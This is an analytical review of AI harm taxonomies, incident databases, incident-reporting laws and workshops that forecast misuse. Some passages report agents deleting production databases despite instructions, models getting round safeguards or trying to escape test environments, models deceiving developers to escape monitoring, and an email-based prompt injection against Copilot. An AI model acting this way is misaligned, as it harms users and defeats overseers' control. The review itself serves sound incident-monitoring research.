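Near-perfect agreement can indicate a problem with the rating process. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* reports that a model and a person agreed exactly on incidents involving chatbots in one comparison. No other pair came close, and the researchers suspected that labels had leaked during the rating, so they did not rely on the result.

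The way reports are written matters as well as the definitions. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* checked a list of security risks in language-model software by having three models sort 6,639 incidents. All but 342 came from databases of security flaws, whose entries read like engineering notes. The other 342 came from AIAAIC and read like news stories, and the researchers consider their measurements for these weaker.

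### Two projects that used AIAAIC data

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used the working group's annotations to rank types of harm by urgency. They had 816 annotations, made between 14 March and 11 April 2024, each naming a group that suffered the harm. They ranked nine such groups by severity, with artists at the bottom and the general public at the top, and stressed that this order was only an illustration.

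Each type of harm then gets a score between 0 and 1, based on how often it affects each group. Vei and colleagues define the score as the area under a curve, but it simplifies to the average rank of the affected groups minus 0.5, all divided by 9. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, which means an average rank of about 8.2. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

The score therefore depends on who suffers a harm, not how badly. Users rank sixth of the nine groups, so a user's death counts for less than a fake video that misleads the general public. Vei and colleagues conclude that political harm needs urgent attention, but this follows largely from ranking the general public first. When they tried the most extreme rankings of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

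They also found that swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups hardly affected the ranking, though this is a small change, since reversing the order completely would take 36 swaps. The highest and lowest types of harm stayed the same when they deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few entries, but not whether the annotators agreed, because random deletion leaves their differences in place.

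The data also cover fewer than 816 cases. The annotations' dates fall within the working group's test, so they probably concern no more than its 39 incidents. Vei and colleagues count 40 "incidents" of human rights harm to vulnerable groups alone, which is possible only if they counted some incidents more than once. An incident that ten volunteers annotated could then count ten times as much as one that a single volunteer annotated.

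The taxonomy seems to have changed during the test. Vei and colleagues refer to version 1.7, and their data list "psychological" and "emotional & psychological" as separate types, probably because the working group renamed the category partway through. Environmental harm does not appear.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* checks the coverage of its 66-type scheme, HARM66+, against the AIAAIC repository. It reports that the scheme covers every harm in the repository's more than 1,500 incidents. It also tests the scheme on harms from 16 works of science fiction.

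The taxonomy's designers compared its 11 categories of harm with 11 ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care. They found strong consensus among the theories that harms in nine of the categories are wrong, and moderate consensus on the other two. But theories could agree that a harm is wrong even if annotators would classify it differently. If police use face recognition to follow people home from a protest, one annotator might choose "loss of social privacy" and another the entry for tracking people because of their political beliefs. The designers report no test in which annotators had to make such choices.

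## What incident databases count and what they leave out

Annotators can only classify cases already in a database. The AIID, OECD AIM and AIAAIC use different methods to find cases and different rules for including them. Two of their totals differ by a factor of ten, and none of the three databases shows how often AI systems cause harm.

### How a case gets in

The AIID depends on people who send in links, mostly to news articles. By about April 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Most contributors submit articles they come across, though some run keyword searches. Human editors check each submission for a distinct event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and group articles about the same event under one entry. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for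 Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

OECD AIM takes clusters of articles about the same AI-related event from a news service called Event Registry and uses language models to classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. AIAAIC's staff select entries by hand (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*).

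| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Submissions, mostly news articles | Automatic news feed | Submissions and other public sources |
| Who admits them | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm (incidents) or plausible future harm (hazards) | Actual or potential harm, and controversies |
| Technology | AI | AI | AI, algorithms and automation |
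| Total | 1,460 incidents (about April 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (about April 2026) | More than 1,500 incidents and issues (2024) |

Both April totals have since grown. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) on 27 July 2026. In mid-September, the OECD monitor showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. The AIID had reached Incident 1697 by then, but its incident numbers are serial numbers and don't give the total.

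Hazards, which make up more than a third of AIM's entries, account for part of the gap, and duplicates account for another part. AIM groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so if a robotaxi injures a cyclist in March and the cyclist sues in June, the lawsuit may be counted as a second incident. AIM also includes articles about a trend or a warning instead of a single event. One entry is an appeal by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights for urgent regulation of AI. Another, the OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), summarises an industry report on security breaches. AIM also classed an account of job losses as an incident, although it described the account as "unverified and anonymous".

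For the self-harm example in the monitoring paper, researchers searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. AIM had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AIID had 12 matches, six of them individual cases. The searches used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but AIM's larger total did not mean that it included more victims.

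Editors' choices also affect the totals. The AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos there prompted editors to search older local coverage. The search added cases that the international press had missed, but Kosovo's share of the new entries, about a tenth, is not a reliable estimate of its share of AI incidents worldwide in those months.

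### Three definitions of an incident

A database's editors can revise its rules at any time, but a legal definition is harder to change and determines who must report what to the authorities. The OECD definition is only a recommendation, while the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, impose duties. The table follows the wording that Sidhu and colleagues give for each definition.

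| | OECD: "AI incident" | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or after someone steals or tampers with its weights |
| Infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Only as part of a catastrophe |
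| Rights | Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Not covered |
| Property and environment | Any harm, including harm to communities | Serious harm | Only as part of a catastrophe |
| Harm that has not happened | Not an incident, but may be a hazard | Not covered | A model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
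| Deadline | None | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). AIM counts this as an incident because customers lost reservations and records. It would not count under SB 53, because nobody was hurt, nobody stole a model and the damage was far from catastrophic. It could count under the AI Act if the lost data amounted to "serious harm to property", which is open to dispute.

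SB 53 would require a report if a model in ordinary use deceived its developer to escape monitoring and this clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Under the OECD definition, the same event would be at most a hazard, not an incident.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and already applies. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version of the New York act would have covered only events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage. In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act requires incident reports about "high-risk" systems, and Article 55 requires them from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

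These laws will add little to the public databases. The monitoring paper points out that neither American law requires the authorities to publish the reports, and that European reports go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine or share them. The American laws also cover only a handful of developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law should be based on how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it, instead of on the cost of training the model. If a company builds an agent on a model that anyone can download, the model's developer may never hear that the agent has failed.

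### How incidents get lost

An incident has to pass six stages to enter a database, according to the monitoring paper. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. The losses compound: if half of all incidents passed each stage, fewer than one in 60 would reach the database, and if four in five did, only about a quarter would.

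The case of the refused loan applicant in the earlier example probably drops out at the first or second stage. A chatbot that insults an American customer is much more likely to be recorded, because the customer can post a screenshot, reporters like such stories and the company has to respond. News coverage therefore favours events that are sudden, strange and easy to explain.

The monitoring paper finds that news-based databases also overrepresent events reported in English, although some AIID contributors use translation software to cover events reported in other languages. The Kosovo search suggests how many cases a determined editor might find in other countries whose news rarely reaches the English-language press.

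Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all AIID entries give a title, a date, the system involved and the organisation alleged to have used it, but most lack the optional classifications of harm and technical cause. A security team looking for every incident with the same software fault would therefore miss many.

Companies could supply the missing detail but seldom do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that both the developers and the users of AI report too little. Companies also don't notice every failure themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

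### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though much of the language was generic. In a peer-reviewed study, Chincholikar and Chawla asked whether companies involved in AI incidents already reported in the news mention those incidents in their filings.

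One study tried to match the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to listed American companies. It excluded 398 incidents that named no identifiable organisation, 400 whose organisation could not be identified confidently, and 243 that involved private companies. Removing a few foreign and delisted companies left 307 incidents involving 21 companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of those incidents.

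The researchers then searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that each company filed in the 12 months after the incident.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

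Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. A filing could therefore include a general warning about self-driving cars without mentioning a televised crash.

The seven incidents for which companies made some specific disclosure mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property website, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi company, Cruise. The study found no sign that companies disclosed serious harms more often than less serious ones, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

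To check whether their keyword searches had missed anything, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents in full and found no further disclosures. With a sample of only 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would mean some 20 more disclosed incidents. Even then, more than 90% of the 307 incidents would have had no specific disclosure.

None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors what is financially important, and a harm can be terrible for one family without affecting a large company's profits. The researchers also did not search press releases, company blogs or calls with investors. But all 307 incidents were already public, so the study does not cover incidents that only the company knows about, which would be easier to keep quiet about.

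### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

*Scoop*, a September 2026 article for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), provides some evidence of how many such incidents there may be. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round safeguards or trying to escape a closed test environment. The sources said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

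The number is far larger than the AIID's total, but the two totals cover different things. Many of the incidents happened during internal tests, including some in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a model that misbehaved in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents without affecting anyone's computer. Other incidents had real victims, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers can learn little about harm from a total that mixes both kinds, but it shows that companies have evidence about near misses that no public database contains.

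A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a scheme in which participating companies would disclose certain AI agent failures and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Future Society, a nonprofit, has called for a US national database to which companies could report incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

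### One failure or many, and harms without a date

Even complete company records would leave open how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people.

The AIID's entries from summer 2026 count incidents in two different ways. Moderation software used by the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 people wrongly, and the database counts this as one incident. But it has at least eight separate entries for lawyers who filed documents with citations or quotations invented by AI, one for each court case. Each choice is reasonable, since the bans came from one company's system and the lawyers made their mistakes independently. Comparing the two totals, however, would make faulty citations look like a bigger problem than wrongful bans, although the bans affected a thousand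 times as many people.

Slow harms are even harder to record, because they may not happen at any one moment. The AIID has an entry for pricing software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, drivers lost a little money each time they filled up, perhaps for years, and no single purchase would have made the news. The entry has a single date, in June 2022. AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires a "sudden" event, so harms like this fit better among the issues and controversies that AIAAIC also collects.

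CSET's separate category for harm issues doesn't solve the problem, because it is meant for harm that has not occurred, and these drivers would already have paid. Only five of the 148 new AIID entries concern prices, employment or similar economic harms, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. Atherton warns against reading these numbers as frequencies. The difference is what one would expect if scam victims are more likely to have a story to report than people whose bills rise slightly because of a pricing algorithm.

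The monitoring paper recommends surveys and data from platforms for harms that are very common, private or spread thinly across a population. For example, researchers can ask a thousand teenagers whether anyone has made a fake nude of them, including those who never told a teacher or a reporter.

### SORT: separating danger from use

The same paper proposes a framework, called SORT, for working with the existing, imperfect data. A rising number of incidents can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. SORT is meant to separate the first two explanations.

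The analyst starts with a precise question that names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In the paper's main example, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicide or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst more interested in teenagers, or in one kind of chatbot, would write a different question and might get a different answer.

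The analyst then estimates exposure, meaning how often the opportunity arose, and harm, meaning how often the risk event happened. Direct measurements are best. If none exist, the analyst can combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range is too wide to be useful, the analyst should abstain. Incident databases provide a minimum for harm, since the true count cannot be lower than what they have reliably recorded.

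For the chatbot question, the researchers combined estimates of how many Americans use chatbots with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's test results on how often its models responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
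| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Finally, the analyst sorts the result into one of four trajectories. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "receding" if both fall, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises. The chatbot case is mitigating, even though the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers gave this classification a 59% probability, with a 32% chance that the data could not support any classification and a 10% chance that the problem was escalating.

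The absolute figures are less reliable than the direction of change. OpenAI measured the rate of bad responses in conversations chosen for being challenging, so applying that rate to every relevant conversation probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, partly because Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini. SORT therefore still depends on what companies disclose.

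The researchers correctly argue that a stable reporting bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next, but press interest in AI has not been stable. The method also works poorly for deliberate harm, because criminals don't publish how many people they tried to deceive. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Because the analyst has to name the harm at the start, SORT cannot be used to discover a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

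### A registry for agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to deal with duplicates and missing technical detail. It covers AI agents and autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a source they could open and a quotation supporting the claim, and set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

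The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that was only shown to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. The registry labels this "demonstrated" because there was no evidence that any customer had lost data.

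Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but that share depends mostly on how the events became public. Of the 202 attacks and accidents observed in ordinary use, 179 caused harm. Of the 285 weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported to the maker, only five did. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of harmful records would fall even if agents were no safer.

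The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involved an attacker's hidden instructions. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a customer's database by mistake.

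The registry needs a public source for every record, so it cannot include incidents that companies keep to themselves. It also leaves out deepfakes, tests for bias and older kinds of software that decide who qualifies for something, so the refused loan would not appear. Sources rarely explain whether a safeguard worked, and 390 of the 487 records lack this information. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's answers, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and their planned process for independent corrections was not yet running when they froze the data.

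## Taxonomies drawn from expert and public workshops

People at a workshop can discuss harms that no incident database has recorded, either because they haven't happened yet or because the victims never found out about them.

### How a harm workshop works

Suppose the bank in the loan example holds a workshop before it starts using its scoring system. If the organisers invite only data scientists and managers, the group will probably talk about data errors and the risk of a fine. A debt adviser might point out that refused customers often turn to more expensive lenders, and a mother returning to work might be the only person who asks how the system treats a gap in employment.

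The organisers then usually brief participants on what the technology can do and give them examples or short scenarios, such as a customer who is refused a loan a week before she is due to buy a flat. Small groups discuss what could go wrong and write down each idea. Somebody then sorts similar ideas into categories and names each one. For example, "can't buy the flat" and "has to borrow at a higher rate" might both go under "financial loss".

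Workshop participants seldom have the final say over how their ideas are grouped. In the three expert exercises described below, a small writing team chose the final categories, so the published lists reflect that team's judgement as well as the discussion. The AIAAIC working group was unusual in deciding by rough consensus.

Researchers can also put the same kind of prompts to people in a survey. This reaches more people and nobody can talk over anyone else, but participants can't build on each other's ideas.

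### DeepMind's list of language-model risks

Slattery and colleagues based their Domain Taxonomy on six risk areas that came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues published a long first version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, in 2021. They had finished it that summer, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues published a shorter revision, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, in 2022.

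According to the revision, DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held discussions and "horizon-scanning" workshops, in which they listed known risks and tried to foresee new ones. They then reviewed the literature to understand these risks better and look for gaps, reading sources that ranged from gender studies and political science to safety research, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks by common themes into six areas.

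The account of the workshops is a few sentences long and omits the number of sessions and participants, the prompts they worked from, and how they settled disagreements. The first version has a different emphasis, with most risks coming from published work and others from the team's own experience. Readers can't tell which risks came out of a workshop, so the taxonomy is weak evidence of what workshops add to a literature review. The 23 people who wrote the revision all worked at DeepMind, three while also holding a university post, and the group acknowledges that further perspectives are needed.

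They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated".

| Risk area | Observed by 2022 | Anticipated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech; exclusionary norms; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaks of sensitive information | Correct guesses about someone's private life |
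| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad advice | None |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation | Help with cyberattacks; fraud and scams; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Assistants that reinforce stereotypes of gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; use of people's trust to get private information; manipulation |
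| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Use of energy and water | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to benefits |

An exclusionary norm is an assumption that leaves some people out, such as a definition of "family" that requires a married man and woman with a child. Information hazards differ from misinformation because the information is true, as when a model reveals someone's real phone number. The table lists 20 risks, but the revision still gives the first version's total of 21.

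"Observed" means that researchers had found evidence of the risk in a language model, not necessarily that it had hurt anybody. In one case cited for bad advice, medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether an imaginary patient should kill themselves, and it replied, "I think you should". CSET would record this as a harm issue, since no real patient received the reply. Disinformation counts as observed partly because a college student showed that GPT-3 could write convincing fake news.

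An anticipated risk had no such evidence yet, but Weidinger and colleagues considered it likely enough to deserve attention, usually because of experience with other technologies. For example, they expected people to confide in human-like systems because participants in an earlier study had told a human-like chatbot more about themselves than they told a machine-like one.

### Which anticipated risks have appeared

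Fraud is the clearest case, since scams and impersonation account for 27 of the AIID's 148 new entries from summer 2026.

The lawyers who filed court documents with citations invented by AI relied on it too much. They may have trusted it because it seemed human, which is the reason Weidinger and colleagues gave for people trusting conversational systems, or they may have been in a hurry and trusted it for the same reason they would trust a search engine. A news report is unlikely to show which.

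The evidence on private information is more indirect. The SORT estimate for 2025 suggests that Americans often talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, so people do tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. But the estimate doesn't show that any company has exploited these disclosures, which is the harm DeepMind's researchers anticipated.

Incident reports are a poor way to check the economic predictions, because they rarely record gradual losses such as an illustrator's falling income. Labour statistics or surveys of artists would test them better.

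Weidinger and colleagues also left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and the working conditions of people who label training data, because these fell outside the scope of the exercise. Their category for cyberattacks covers people who use a model to write malicious code, so it is a poor fit for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out themselves.

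Predictions are also more likely to come true when their categories are broad. Someone was almost certain to use a language model for fraud eventually, so a prediction of when or how often would have been more impressive. Broad categories also make it harder for companies to assess individual risks. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls taxonomies like those of DeepMind and Shelby and colleagues invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for this purpose. The risk from false information, for example, may be high when someone asks a model about politics and low when they ask it for a short story.

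### Oxford, 2017: how people might misuse AI

An earlier workshop, held on 19 and 20 February 2017, dealt only with deliberate harm. Three research institutes from the universities of Oxford and Cambridge brought together specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports the results and lists 36 participants.

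On the first morning, speakers gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, concentrating on risks they thought had received too little attention. In the afternoon, small groups discussed possible attacks and then possible defences. Some participants stayed for a second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors drafted the report from notes and further research, then sent it to all the participants and to other experts. They state that not all participants necessarily endorse its findings.

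The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets employees speak openly about their company's weaknesses, but it also means readers can't tell whether a prediction about hacking came from a security engineer or a philosopher.

Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead, to roughly 2023. They expected AI to reduce the work needed for existing attacks, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. For instance, spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one victim, works better than mass email but takes time. Software that writes the messages removes that limit. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as impersonation with synthetic speech, swarms of small drones, and attacks on weaknesses in AI systems. They thought attacks would become more effective,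 better targeted and harder to trace.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts threats from deliberate misuse of AI into digital, physical and political security. The political group includes automated surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video. The paper excludes indirect harms such as mass unemployment, as well as races between developers that lead them to neglect safety.

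### London, 2019: ranking future crimes

Researchers at University College London (UCL) and its Dawes Centre for Future Crime went further and asked participants to rank the threats. They first collected examples of AI and crime from research, news and fiction. In February 2019 they held a two-day workshop for 31 people: 14 academics, 10 from the police, defence and government, and 7 from business. Most worked in Britain.

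The organisers gave a briefing on each of four themes, such as fake content, with examples of possible crimes. Participants then worked in mixed groups of four to six, and could add crimes of their own. They rated each crime on four scales:

- **Harm** to victims or society
- **Profit** to the criminal, which includes non-financial aims such as terror
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be
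- **Defeatability**, on which a high score means that the crime is hard to stop

For each scale, a group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares. Participants wrote each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes until the worst were on the right. This technique, called Q-sorting, saves people from arguing over the exact order of middling cases. But the ratings are relative, because a full grid always has one crime in the worst column, even if the group thinks that none of the 16 is very dangerous.

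The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores, and rescaled each of the four sets of averages so that it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then combined them:

threat = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

Suppose a crime scores 1.0 for achievability, 0.5 for defeatability, −1.5 for harm and 0.5 for profit. Achievability and defeatability add up to 1.5, while harm and profit add up to −1.0. The threat score is the lower sum, −1.0. The crime would be easy to commit and fairly hard to stop, but it ranks low because of its low harm rating.

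| Level | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disruption of AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Misuse of military robots; sale of fake "AI" services; poisoning of training data; AI-driven cyberattacks; attack drones; locking people out of online services; tricking face recognition; market manipulation |
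| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art or music |

Impersonation came top overall. The organisers give the number of categories as 18, but describe the 20 in the table.

Stalking is near the bottom because each case concerns one victim and the crime is hard to commit on a large scale. Participants therefore rated its harm as low, although the organisers stress that it can be extremely damaging. Scale affects the whole ranking in this way. An analyst using the CSET framework would record the harm to the victim whether or not the crime could be committed on a large scale.

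### How the misuse forecasts have fared

Both workshops correctly predicted that synthetic voices would be used to cause harm. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) found 35 reported incidents of harm from speech generators between 2019 and 2023, roughly the period that Brundage and colleagues considered. Callers in the United States used synthetic voices to report false bomb threats, which led police to close schools and hospitals. Callers also used them to get armed officers sent to an innocent person's home. Other people cloned the voices of dead children for videos in which the children appeared to describe their own murders.

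These cases also show how hard it is to foresee whom a technique will harm. The UCL participants imagined criminals impersonating a child to get money from elderly parents, or impersonating a politician to damage that politician's reputation. In the hoax calls, the victim may never hear the voice. Hutiri and colleagues point out that the deceived police officers are hard to classify because they are victims but also do some of the damage. They also object that a later version of DeepMind's taxonomy associates impersonation with fraud, when many impersonators want to sway an election or provoke people.

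The rising share of deliberate incidents in the MIT tracker and the fake election videos from Kosovo also broadly fit the forecasts. None of this evidence tests the predictions about drones. The UCL participants considered the 15 years to 2034, so it is too early to dismiss the forecast that driverless cars could be used as weapons.

The UCL ranking had no category for sexual images made with AI, which was a serious omission. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a later workshop, reports that one study collected 3,512 AI-made images of child sexual abuse from a dark web forum. Assessors considered 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real ones. People at that workshop also discussed criminals who make fake explicit images of children and use them for blackmail. The UCL participants had ranked blackmail with fake evidence high, but the images themselves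 needed a category too. Such a category might still have ranked low, because the rating system favoured crimes against large numbers of people.

Neither workshop can fairly be judged by counting its correct predictions. Brundage and colleagues mostly wrote that attacks "may" become cheaper or more common, without giving probabilities, and the UCL scores only compare crimes with one another. Later events can't prove either wrong in the way they could a specific forecast, such as 10,000 voice-cloning frauds by 2023.

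### Asking people who are not experts

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public to come up with harms that AI might cause. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups. The 295 Americans who responded took a median of 25 minutes.

The survey described two imaginary systems. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots and image generators of the time, and "Tech-X 10" was a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge and access to other devices. Participants listed tasks for each system and chose the one they thought would change most. They then described what would happen if someone misused the system for that task or if it worked badly, and who would suffer most. Finally, they considered a world in which nobody built the system, and decided whether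 anyone should build it.

Three researchers read about a quarter of the answers and developed a set of labels, which GPT-4 then applied to the rest. GPT-4 agreed reasonably well with the researchers on a sample of answers about harm that they had also labelled (Cohen's kappa of about 0.66), but small differences between the percentages mean little.

When participants thought about misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, misinformation or damage to mental health. When they thought about systems that worked badly, 30% mentioned physical effects, probably in part because medicine was one of the tasks they chose most often. Psychological harm may be so prominent here because people can easily imagine it happening to them. CSET's AIID version has no category for it.

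Mun and colleagues compared the answers with a list of harms drawn up by experts and found three that the list lacked or covered in less detail: distrust of AI, distrust of institutions, and stalled progress in areas such as science. One participant expected people to lose trust in doctors after a medical system failed. But only about 6% of participants mentioned distrust of institutions in answer to either question. The UCL organisers had also used loss of trust in public institutions as an example of harm five years earlier, so the idea was not new to experts in general.

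Stalled progress had the highest average severity of any theme when participants considered misuse, at 7.5 on an eight-point scale. Only 2% of participants raised it, so that average comes from about six people.

The survey's most original result concerns the harms of not building an AI system, which no list of harms from AI systems would include. One participant worried that immigrants would struggle to get translation help without the system. How bad participants thought it would be to go without a system predicted their final decision better than how much harm they expected from building it. Of the participants, 83% ultimately wanted someone to build the system they had chosen. A product team that considers only the harms of its software could miss what people lose when it withdraws the software.

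Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, studied the narrower question of which harms people expect from which kinds of bias. Their participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly computer scientists aged 18 to 25, who first attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two short scenarios about a biased system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. For example, a scenario might ask the student to imagine being a patient whose hospital uses software trained on data from other kinds of people.

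The 40 vignettes covered every combination of two settings, five types of bias and four roles. In medicine, the roles were a patient, marginalised groups of patients, a developer and a hospital. Students chose up to two harms from a list, and answered an extra question about representational harm when the role was a patient or job applicant. The results table lists the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most common choice if none reached half. Each of the 251 students answered two vignettes, so each vignette had about 12 or 13 respondents, and seven people could decide whether a harm was listed.

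ECHO's participants chose from a list of harms taken from Shelby and colleagues, so they could not add one that experts had missed. The researchers removed the list's societal harms, which they considered too diffuse to trace to one design decision. A student who thought a biased hiring system would deepen inequality across a country therefore could not record that harm. ChatGPT-4 drafted the vignettes and then answered the questions about them alongside the students, so its assumptions could affect both the vignettes and the answers.

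The design used by Tantalaki and colleagues is better suited to comparing reactions to known harms than to finding new ones, because the students were imagining themselves in the role of a patient or a hospital. The harms the students expected varied with the setting and the role, which can help a developer decide whom to consult about a particular bias. Many of the studies in the disability review by Wang and colleagues drew on disabled people's experience of real products, so the review includes blind users who cannot check an app's description of a photograph.

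### Who takes part, and what they have just read

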